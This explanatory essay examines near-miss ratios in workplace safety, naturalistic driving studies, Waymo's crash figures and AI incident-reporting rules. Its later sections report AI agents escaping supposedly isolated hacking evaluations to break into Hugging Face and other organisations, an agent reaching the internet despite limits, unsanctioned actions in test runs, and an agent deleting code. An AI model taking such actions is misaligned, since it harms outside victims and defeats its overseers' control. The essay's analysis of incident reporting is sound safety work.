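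The largest injury reductions come from Krause, Seymour and Sloat (1999), who tracked up to 73 companies that had adopted a behaviour-based method. Recordable injuries were 26% lower on average after one year and 69% lower after five. Krause's firm sold the method, and the study had no control group. Injury rates were also falling across American industry, but at the average pace between 1993 and 2016 they would have dropped only about 20% in five years. The general decline therefore can't explain most of the 69% reduction.

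Selection and luck may explain more. Only companies that kept the programme for five years could contribute to the last figure, and companies with disappointing results were probably more likely to drop it. Companies may also start a programme after an unusually bad year. If the firm in the first section, which averages 15 recordable injuries a year, started one after a year with 21, it could expect a 29% fall the next year even if the programme did nothing. A baseline covering several years reduces this error. Workers might also hide injuries once managers start watching the numbers.

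Even if the whole reduction was real, it was a reduction in recordable injuries, most of which could not have killed anyone. The Texas City refinery had a large behavioural programme and an improving injury rate before the explosion.

Deaths are too rare for most trials to measure, or for one firm to tell whether its own risk has halved. Researchers could study far fewer workers if they instead counted serious precursors, such as work on live equipment or falls that a harness stopped. Someone other than the staff would have to record these events, because a programme that encourages reporting will increase the number that staff report even if it prevents some of them.

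## Near-crashes and serious crashes, with human and automated drivers

Studies of driving can avoid the reporting problem, because cameras and sensors can record close calls whether or not the driver mentions them, and the odometer measures exposure. In naturalistic driving studies, researchers fit instruments to people's cars and then let them drive as usual.

### The 100-Car study

The best-known early example, *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), recorded 241 drivers in the Washington, DC, area over about two million miles. Each car had five camera views and sensors for braking, swerving and the distance to other vehicles. Software flagged events such as hard braking, and trained staff watched the video to decide what had happened.

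They counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, even a tyre hitting a kerb. In a near-crash, someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. They called milder conflicts "incidents". The police heard about only 15 of the 82 crashes.

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, a follow-up by Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), used the 69 crashes with complete data, along with 761 near-crashes. The study also recorded 8,295 incidents, giving a ratio of about 1:11:120. But only five of the 69 crashes injured someone or set off an airbag, and 36 were light knocks or tyre strikes. Heinrich would therefore have put most of the events in this study's top layer near the bottom of his pyramid.

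The 11 is also an average over very different hazards:

| Conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| With the vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| With the vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| With a vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |

Even conflicts with the vehicle ahead aren't a single class. When that vehicle was slowing down but still moving, there were 175 near-crashes and no crashes. When it had stopped, there were 131 near-crashes and 15 crashes. If the ratio were the same in both situations, the chance of all 15 crashes falling in the second group would be

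$$\left(\tfrac{131}{306}\right)^{15} \approx 0.000003.$$

If a fleet manager counted every hard stop behind another vehicle, most of those stops would be of a kind that never ended in a crash during the study.

### Using near-crashes in place of crashes

Near-crashes appeal to researchers because they are so common. Dingus and colleagues estimated 8.7 crashes with the vehicle ahead per million miles (95% interval 4.4 to 13.0) and 214 near-crashes of the same kind (95% interval 189 to 238). The interval for near-crashes is much narrower relative to the estimate.

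Guo and colleagues asked whether researchers could add near-crashes to crashes when estimating how dangerous something is. They compared the conditions in both kinds of event with those in about 17,000 random six-second clips of ordinary driving. The table gives the odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from ordinary driving, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Factor | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
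|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 (3.9–12.9) | 4.3 (3.5–5.4) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling | 5.6 (2.2–14.0) | 4.3 (3.1–5.9) |
| Wet, icy or otherwise poor surface | 3.1 (1.8–5.3) | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) |
| Bad weather | 1.8 (0.9–3.6) | 1.1 (0.9–1.4) |
| Darkness, dusk or dawn | 1.4 (0.9–2.3) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) |

Adding near-crashes made every estimate more precise and lower. Guo and colleagues showed mathematically that adding them leaves the odds ratio for a risk factor unchanged if the number of near-crashes per crash is the same with and without the factor, but can change it a lot otherwise. In their invented example, there are 1.5 near-crashes per crash among distracted drivers and 6 among the others, and adding the near-crashes lowers the odds ratio for distraction from 4 to 1.43.

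Because all five estimates fell, they concluded that a factor that looks dangerous in near-crash data is at least as dangerous as the data suggest. Five factors are weak evidence for that rule, and traffic density seems to be an exception. Of the 69 crashes, 28 happened in heavier traffic and 41 in light traffic. Of the 761 near-crashes, 517 happened in heavier traffic and 244 in light traffic. The estimated risk of heavier traffic relative to light traffic is therefore about three times as high when one counts near-crashes instead of crashes. One would expect this if busy roads give drivers more occasions to brake hard.

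The study also supports the claim that near-crashes predict crashes for individual drivers. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher frequency of crashes, though most of the crashes were minor. Some of this association may reflect mileage, since people who drive more have more chances of both.

### Knipling's objection

Data on minor crashes can't show whether near-crashes resemble fatal crashes. Ronald Knipling, a truck safety specialist who co-wrote the 100-Car report, argues in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that they generally don't.

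He points out that a crash is defined by its consequences, while most of the other events in these studies are defined by a manoeuvre that researchers chose to look for, so researchers also determine the mix of events. One truck study added 1,118 unintended lane departures to 1,075 other events, and those proportions were not based on real crashes.

The mix of crash types also varies with severity. Among American large-truck crashes in 2012, head-on collisions in which a car had crossed the centre of the road made up 0.2% of crashes that only damaged property, but 17.7% of fatal ones. Pedestrians and cyclists were involved in fewer than 0.1% of the property-damage crashes and 9.1% of the fatal ones.

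Tiredness is his most telling example. In one truck study, a driver falling asleep was the main cause of 1 in 915 events, compared with 3.8% of serious truck crashes in a national investigation. This is probably because a sleeping driver doesn't brake hard or swerve, so sensors that detect these manoeuvres mostly record drivers who are awake. Another study found that events were 1.9 times as likely when drivers were less tired. A haulage firm that used such counts to set working hours might wrongly conclude that tired drivers are safer.

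The problem is worse in some studies than in others. In the 100-Car data, drivers were drowsy in 13% of near-crashes but only 3% of ordinary clips, so near-crashes did show that drowsiness was dangerous, although they understated the danger.

Knipling accepts that crashes and near-crashes in that study agreed closely on several conditions, including weather, where the correlation was 0.99. That correlation is weak evidence of similarity, because most driving takes place in clear weather, so almost any two sets of road events would correlate strongly. The weather was bad in 13% of crashes, 8% of near-crashes and 8% of ordinary driving, so on this measure near-crashes looked more like ordinary driving than like crashes. Triggering events, such as an object in the road, bear more directly on the common-cause claim, and their correlation was only 0.18.

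Knipling also objects to how Guo and colleagues treated drivers' reactions. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes, a difference the researchers attributed to the last stage of the event rather than its cause. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody takes evasive action. But Knipling is right that failing to react is often why a crash happens. Absent or faulty reactions made up 65% of the known driver errors in the investigation of serious truck crashes.

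He still sees some use for near-crashes. For instance, he thinks researchers could compare hard braking with rear-end collisions in traffic, provided they check the match against real crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, a later Virginia Tech study, is more favourable, but it also limits its support to events of high and moderate severity.

### From a close call to a collision

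*Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* predicts the ratio of crashes to near-crashes from variables that describe the event and its setting. Its predictions matched the observed crashes reasonably well, but they were based on only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

Extreme-value models go further and estimate how often crashes will happen from close calls alone. Suppose a camera at a junction measures how many seconds separated each pair of vehicles from a collision. Researchers take the encounters with a margin below some threshold, such as one second, fit a curve to them, and extend it to a margin of zero, where the vehicles touch. If $x$ is how far the margin fell below the threshold, a common choice for the share of these encounters that go beyond $x$ is

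$$P(X > x) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ determines how quickly the most extreme encounters become rare. With a one-second threshold, a collision corresponds to $x = 1$.

The answer is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose the junction has 1,000 such encounters a year and $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds:

| Value of $\xi$ | Predicted crashes a year |
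|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0 (the curve becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$) | 7 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

A fit to 100 encounters would give $\xi$ a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2, which is wider than the gap between the first and third rows.

More data would reduce that error, but the estimate would still depend on the assumption that crashes lie on the same curve as close calls, meaning that whatever shrinks a margin from 0.8 seconds to 0.2 also shrinks it to zero. The 100-Car study gives a reason to doubt this. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes with a recorded response, but in only 5 of 14 crashes. A curve fitted to drivers who braked late may poorly predict crashes among drivers who never braked. Even a correct estimate would cover only collisions, so predicting deaths would also require a model of speed and injury.

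### Why developers look at minor events

Developers of automated cars have a strong reason to want such methods. On the streets where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates, human drivers have about 0.23 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or death. A new company with a million driverless miles would probably have no such crashes even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. It would need about 13 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its rate was lower than theirs. Minor collisions and hard braking provide data much sooner.

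Near misses can also help as training examples, because an automated vehicle can learn from them however often they would have ended in a crash. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training a vehicle on simulation data with a better mix of near misses and outright failures improved its safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's own facility.

Inferring deaths from minor crashes is riskier, because automated drivers may have a different ratio of minor to fatal crashes from human drivers. Software doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, so it may avoid many of the worst human crashes while still having small bumps in car parks. But a car that drives carefully in ordinary traffic might also fail to recognise an overturned lorry and hit it at full speed. If every car in the fleet runs the same software, they would all have that fault, and there might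 be no earlier minor collisions to reveal it.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman is sceptical of the industry's argument that fewer severe crashes make its cars safe enough. He regards a net reduction in harm as only the starting point. A developer that has counted only minor crashes hasn't yet shown that its cars reduce net harm.

### Did Waymo's crashes fall equally at every severity?

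Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to partly answer the question. In a June statement, Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March, with human driving in the same areas. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reported. The intervals are approximate and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

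| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

The first two reductions are the same, but serious crashes appear to have fallen further. If they had also fallen by 82%, the expected number would be nine, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 2%. This suggests a larger reduction, but the count could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it and marks the case as unknown until it obtains the report. Two more confirmed cases would bring the count to five, and the chance of five or fewer is about 12%.

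The estimated reduction in serious injuries has changed as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At today's human benchmark, that would mean about two crashes instead of an expected 13. Waymo put the reduction at 92% in its previous update, while its figures for airbag deployments and for any injury were almost the same as now.

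The human figures are uncertain as well. Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police, but it makes no such correction for airbag or serious crashes. If some of those also go unreported, the true reductions are larger than the table shows. The lowest layer, minor collisions, is even harder to compare. Waymo has to report collisions that cause even slight damage. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. There is no reliable count of such collisions among human drivers.

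The reductions also differ between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 340 expected from human drivers, and 73 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 139 expected. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. This may help explain why serious crashes fell further, if rear-end collisions in city traffic tend to be milder than collisions at intersections.

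Human drivers would have about 17 injury crashes for each serious one, whereas Waymo has had 52. Because Waymo has had only three serious crashes, its true ratio could be anywhere from about 18 to 250, but it is probably higher than the human one. An analyst who applied the human ratio to Waymo's 156 injury crashes would have predicted nine serious crashes instead of three. That mistake would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but it could just as easily make another company's software look safer than it is.

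Deaths are too rare to settle the question. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so if Waymo's cars were only average, they would have about two deaths in their 220 million miles. Average drivers would have about an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death. It would take about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that Waymo beats the average, and far more to measure by how much. The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's data come only from urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also keeps changing its software, so some of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

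## Near-miss reporting for AI systems

An automated car's odometer measures how much it is used, and the main harm to worry about is a collision. Use and harm are both harder to measure for general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. These systems can give bad medical advice, delete a company's files or help a fraudster, and few people outside the developer know how often anyone uses them. Researchers who want developers to report near misses with these systems have mostly borrowed their arguments from aviation and health care, along with Heinrich's figure of 300.

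### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has included near misses from the start. When Sean McGregor was developing the database in 2021, his definition of an incident covered close calls with AI systems as well as cases where they had done actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The database now collects reports of any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

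The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as an injury or a violation of human rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident a hazard. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug and the user doesn't take it, the AI Incident Database counts the case as an incident, but the OECD counts it as a hazard. The two bodies' incident totals therefore cover different parts of Heinrich's pyramid.

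Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages. An invented case of a coding agent shows how they differ:

1. Hazard: the agent can delete files without asking anyone to confirm.
2. Situation: a company connects the agent to its live customer database.
3. Near miss: the agent orders a deletion, but an engineer cancels it in time.
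4. Harm event: the data are gone.

The fourth stage is realistic, since Wei and Heim mention a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. They call only the last two stages incidents. They use "hazard" to mean a flaw in the system, whereas the OECD's hazard is closer to their near miss. The first two stages are precursors, and a careful reviewer could spot both before the agent had done anything wrong.

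Hospitals also distinguish near misses, where a safeguard worked, from no-harm events, where the patient was lucky, and this distinction matters for AI. In *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania (2001) give the example of a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. If someone stops the prescription, that is a near miss. If the patient takes a related antibiotic and happens not to react, that is a no-harm event. Wei and Heim count both as near misses.

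AI companies have many events in which a safeguard caught the problem. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower programs that re-examine the conversations the filters flag, and others that search the logs later. If every blocked reply counted as a near miss, a stricter filter would make a model look more dangerous, just as better checks would raise a hospital's count of intercepted overdoses. Harmful replies that got through but that users happened to ignore would probably be a better measure of the danger, but the developer is least likely to know about those.

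### Where the figure of 300 comes from

Wei and Heim value near misses partly because they are so common. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. That is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. They also give an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events.

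For the second figure they cite Shojania and colleagues (2001), very probably the US government report on patient safety that contains Wald and Shojania's chapter. That chapter relies on Barach and Small's review of reporting systems outside medicine and on *The attributes of medical event-reporting systems* (1998), in which Battles, Kaplan and colleagues designed a reporting system for blood transfusion. The table traces these citations back and adds a parallel estimate from the Institute of Medicine.

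| Source | Near misses per harmful event | Works cited for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim, 2026 | up to 300 | Shojania and colleagues, 2001 |
| Wald and Shojania, 2001 | 3 to 300, including no-harm events | Battles and colleagues, 1998; Barach and Small, 2000 |
| Barach and Small, 2000 | 3 to 300 | March and colleagues, 1991; Battles and colleagues, 1998; Petersen and colleagues, 1998 |
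| Institute of Medicine, 2004 | 7 to 100 | Heinrich, 1931; Bird and Loftus, 1976; two others |

Judging by their titles, none of the three works that Barach and Small cite was meant to measure how often near misses occur. March and colleagues wrote about how organisations learn from very few cases, and Petersen and colleagues tested a computer program that helps doctors hand over patients. The top of Barach and Small's range equals Heinrich's 300 and may well come from him, but none of the 42 works in their printed reference list is by him.

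Heinrich's influence on the same field is easier to document. The Institute of Medicine cites him directly. A paper published by the National Academies identifies him as the source of the long-standing assumption that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, repeats his 300:29:1 ratio but warns that the "law" was only an estimate.

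If the 300 is Heinrich's, it has changed its meaning on the way. He set 300 no-injury accidents against one major injury, but Wei and Heim's harm events include minor harm as well. For injuries of every severity, his ratio gives

$$\frac{300}{29+1} = 10$$

near misses per injury, and Bird's gives about 55. Both numbers fall within the Institute of Medicine's range of 7 to 100, which suggests that the Institute was counting minor injuries too.

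Other medical estimates are much higher. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites a figure of about 7,700 near misses for each serious accident. One would expect a range as wide as 3 to 7,700 when hospitals differ in what they count as a near miss and as harm.

Wei and Heim write that near misses may be similarly valuable for AI if AI incidents occur in proportions like those in health care or other industries. That condition is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it holds, and near misses could be worth studying even if it doesn't. A reader who overlooks the condition might assume that AI has 300 near misses for every harmful incident. A developer that knew of 3,000 near misses might then expect ten harmful incidents, although the published medical estimates would imply anything from fewer than one to 1,000.

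They also repeat a cautious form of the prevention claim, that reducing near misses can reduce harm, citing Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke. But at Norsk Hydro, injuries fell while near-miss reports rose, which is no evidence that a fall in near misses prevents injuries.

The common-cause claim has spread in the same way. Barach and Small state as a fact that the same patterns of causes precede near misses and adverse events. Four years later, the Institute of Medicine wrote that this had not been firmly established in health care. To test the claim for AI, researchers would first have to classify the causes of many near misses and many harmful incidents using the same list. Several such lists exist, and the AI Incident Database hosts some of them, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

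### What developers have to report

By November 2025, Wei and Heim found, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York has since finalised its own law, the RAISE Act. Most of these rules wait for harm. (China's is different in kind, since it requires companies to report illegal content.)

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". These are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Companies must report disruption of infrastructure within two days, deaths within ten and the rest within 15. A company would not have to report the chatbot that recommended a fatal dose unless somebody came to harm.

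California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm results. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

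California's near-miss rule is narrow. As Sidhu and colleagues quote the law, even the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the thieves hadn't yet used the weights, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell the state, although few events would be a clearer warning.

New York's final text adopts California's definition. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

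| Rule | Must a developer report an event that harmed nobody? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | In practice probably December 2027 or later |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | No, but a voluntary code asks for related near-miss data when a developer reports a serious incident | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of a catastrophe | January 2026 |
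| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 |

The first date is an inference. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The voluntary code is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

Sidhu and colleagues report that Dixon and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, want the law to go further and require reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Supporters of broad reporting say it would reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but add up. The obvious drawback is the number of reports. In the nine industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, mandatory systems usually cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

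A broad duty would also need a clear definition, because companies look for gaps. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's exception for evaluations could become a similar gap if developers read it broadly, though it is too early to know whether they will.

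Beyond legal requirements, few arrangements exist for reporting AI near misses. Industries with a long history of dangerous accidents formally monitor near misses to help detect problems. Sidhu and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### The break-ins of 2026

That same month, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own agents probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills joined the attack.

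On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). Reuters (2026) reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India (2026).

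The July attack could count as one incident, because there was one victim, or as 700, because that many agents took part. Anthropic's disclosure counted organisations. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether a failure that recurs, or that many copies of a model share, is one incident or many. Until this is settled, a ratio of minor to major AI incidents could change by a factor of hundreds depending on the counting rule.

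In a smaller example with a clearer count, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14%. Counting actions instead of runs gives a rate nearly twice as high. But the actions fell in fewer runs than the 17 or 18 expected by chance, so either one unsanctioned action tended to lead to another or some runs offered more opportunities. The number of affected runs is therefore the better measure of how often things started to go wrong.

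The Institute's figure is also useful because it includes the 112 runs in which nothing of the kind happened. The break-ins have no such denominator, so four incidents at Anthropic could be a high rate or a low one, depending on how many evaluations the company ran.

The delays are worrying. OpenAI linked the July attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the start of April and about two and a half weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. These dates don't show when Anthropic discovered its breaches or what other companies had heard privately. But if developers had shared such cases in the spring, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own test environments before July. Hearing about the United crew's narrow escape near Dulles could have helped TWA in the same way.

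According to the published accounts, Anthropic's three breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face also came out of an evaluation whose isolation failed. These incidents seem to belong to one hazard class, in which a capable agent is working on a hacking task in an environment that is less closed than its developers think. It is less clear whether the agents acted for similar reasons. METR thought the July attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, but nothing comparable has been established for the other cases.

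These events also show why near misses are hard to separate from harm. A break-in that does limited damage harms the company that suffers it, but it is also a near miss for a much worse attack. California's law might not cover it as either. None of the accounts mentions a death or an injury, so only the clause on deception could apply. That would depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, and on how the state interpreted the exception for evaluations.

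### What developers could learn

Wei and Heim's main argument for reporting near misses is that severe harm is rare, so people who wait for it will learn slowly, and that information about smaller events is spread among developers, the companies that build on their models, users and outside testers. This argument doesn't depend on a ratio of minor to major incidents. For example, a report of one deletion that an engineer stopped could lead other companies to require confirmation before an agent deletes anything.

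Getting the reports is harder. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's confidential reporting system, which many people propose to copy, would work well for AI. American railways tried a similar system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models. Some of aviation's other reporting programmes also depend on trade unions, which are rare in the AI industry. A close relationship between AI companies and whoever receives the reports could make the regulator too friendly to the industry.

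A single reporting system would also struggle to both protect people who report their own mistakes, as aviation's does, and hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, and suggest that AI may need several. Those systems could duplicate some of each other's requirements, as happens in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them.

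A government hotline for AI would probably receive reports of only a small share of the problems that users notice, unless the companies that run the chatbots pass them on. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a European poll of consumers who had problems with products, in which 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

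People still need to report incidents even when monitoring is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were faults in running services, so the share could be quite different for harmful advice or misbehaving agents, but it suggests that relying on logs alone would miss many incidents.

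Unlike airlines and hospitals, AI developers can, in principle, repeat a near miss. If they have saved the agent's instructions, files and permissions, they can put the same model back in the same position 1,000 times. If the near miss was an attempted deletion, and the model orders it again in 40 of those runs, the chance is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 5%. Nuclear engineers have to calculate such probabilities from models of their plants. A single reported AI event could give a usable estimate for that situation, and developers could then check whether a fix had reduced it.

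This depends on records that developers may not have. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing and investigation, and that logs of users' conversations raise privacy problems. Developers also can't replay people's reactions. They can rerun an agent to see how often it would order the deletion, but not how often an engineer would be watching.

There is still no good evidence that near-miss reporting for AI would reduce harm. Wald and Shojania wrote in 2001 that no study had established the value of incident reporting for patient safety. They thought robust data would probably never link reporting directly to better outcomes, partly because hospitals had no standard way of acting on the reports. Wei and Heim don't attempt a full cost-benefit analysis for AI, and they accept that other measures might achieve the same goals better.

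### Why the counts predict little

Most public AI incident data come from events that made the news. The OECD's monitor searches reputable media for reports of harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes potential harm but defines an incident as an event that becomes public. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and encourages them with a leaderboard, where most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than industry. Journalists rarely hear about near misses, such as a deletion that an engineer stopped, so these collections probably contain too few of them. Their incident counts will also rise when reporters become more interested or volunteers work harder.

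In medicine, the source of reports can strongly affect the shape of a pyramid. The organisation that accredits American hospitals set up a database of grave events, which received 1,152 cases in six years, and the patient had died in 76% of them. Of the first 2,000 reports to a voluntary Australian system for anaesthetists, 2% involved a death and 44% described a negligible effect on the patient. The American database, Wald and Shojania explain, consisted mainly of serious events and contained no near misses, so its higher share of deaths does not mean that American patients were 38 times as likely to die when something went wrong.

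Even a complete list of incidents would need a measure of exposure, and it is hard to say what that should be for AI. An older agent that performs 1,000 tasks with ten actions each might have ten near misses, while a newer one that performs 1,000 tasks with 100 actions each might have 50. The newer agent has five times as many near misses per task but half as many per action. Neither rate accounts for differences in risk between actions, such as reading a web page and transferring money.

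Developers also replace their models quickly. A model might have 30 near misses a month and a true ratio of 300 near misses to one serious harm. If the developer replaces it after four months, it will have had 120 near misses and an expected 0.4 serious harms. The chance of no serious harm in that time is about 67%, so the developer would retire most such models without being able to estimate the ratio, even though the ratio was real.

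The next model can have a very different one. More capable systems may make fewer mistakes but do more damage when they make one, because people trust them with more. In this invented example, the numbers move in opposite directions:

| | Errors a year | Chance that an error does severe harm | Expected severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| New model | 200 | 1% | 2 |

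Errors fall by 80% and severe harm doubles. A company that used its error count to decide how much access to give the new model would be reassured even though severe harm had increased. Access may be a better guide to how severe an incident could be, roughly as height is for a fall, since an agent that can only read files cannot delete them.

Copies of a model can all have the same fault, like the cars in an automated fleet. If 1,000 copies of an agent each fail on one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, there will be about one failure a day, and the developer will soon have plenty of small incidents to study. If they all share a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, the average is still one failure a day, but there may be none for years and then 1,000 on the same day. The developer then has a 69% chance of going a whole year without any warning. The 700 agents in the July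 attack were not independent either, because they were exchanging messages, and whatever drew in one could draw in many more.

Some of the most feared harms may have no minor form. A model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen without a series of small outbreaks happening first. A large file of wrong dates and rude replies would be as little use for judging that risk as records of sprained ankles at Texas City were for judging the danger from the tower. The useful precursors would be a model that can supply the missing knowledge when experts test it, and a filter that testers get past. A developer could have both without a single incident on record. Wei and Heim point out that only outside experts may be able to find some hazards of this kind, and that a separate reporting channel may be needed.
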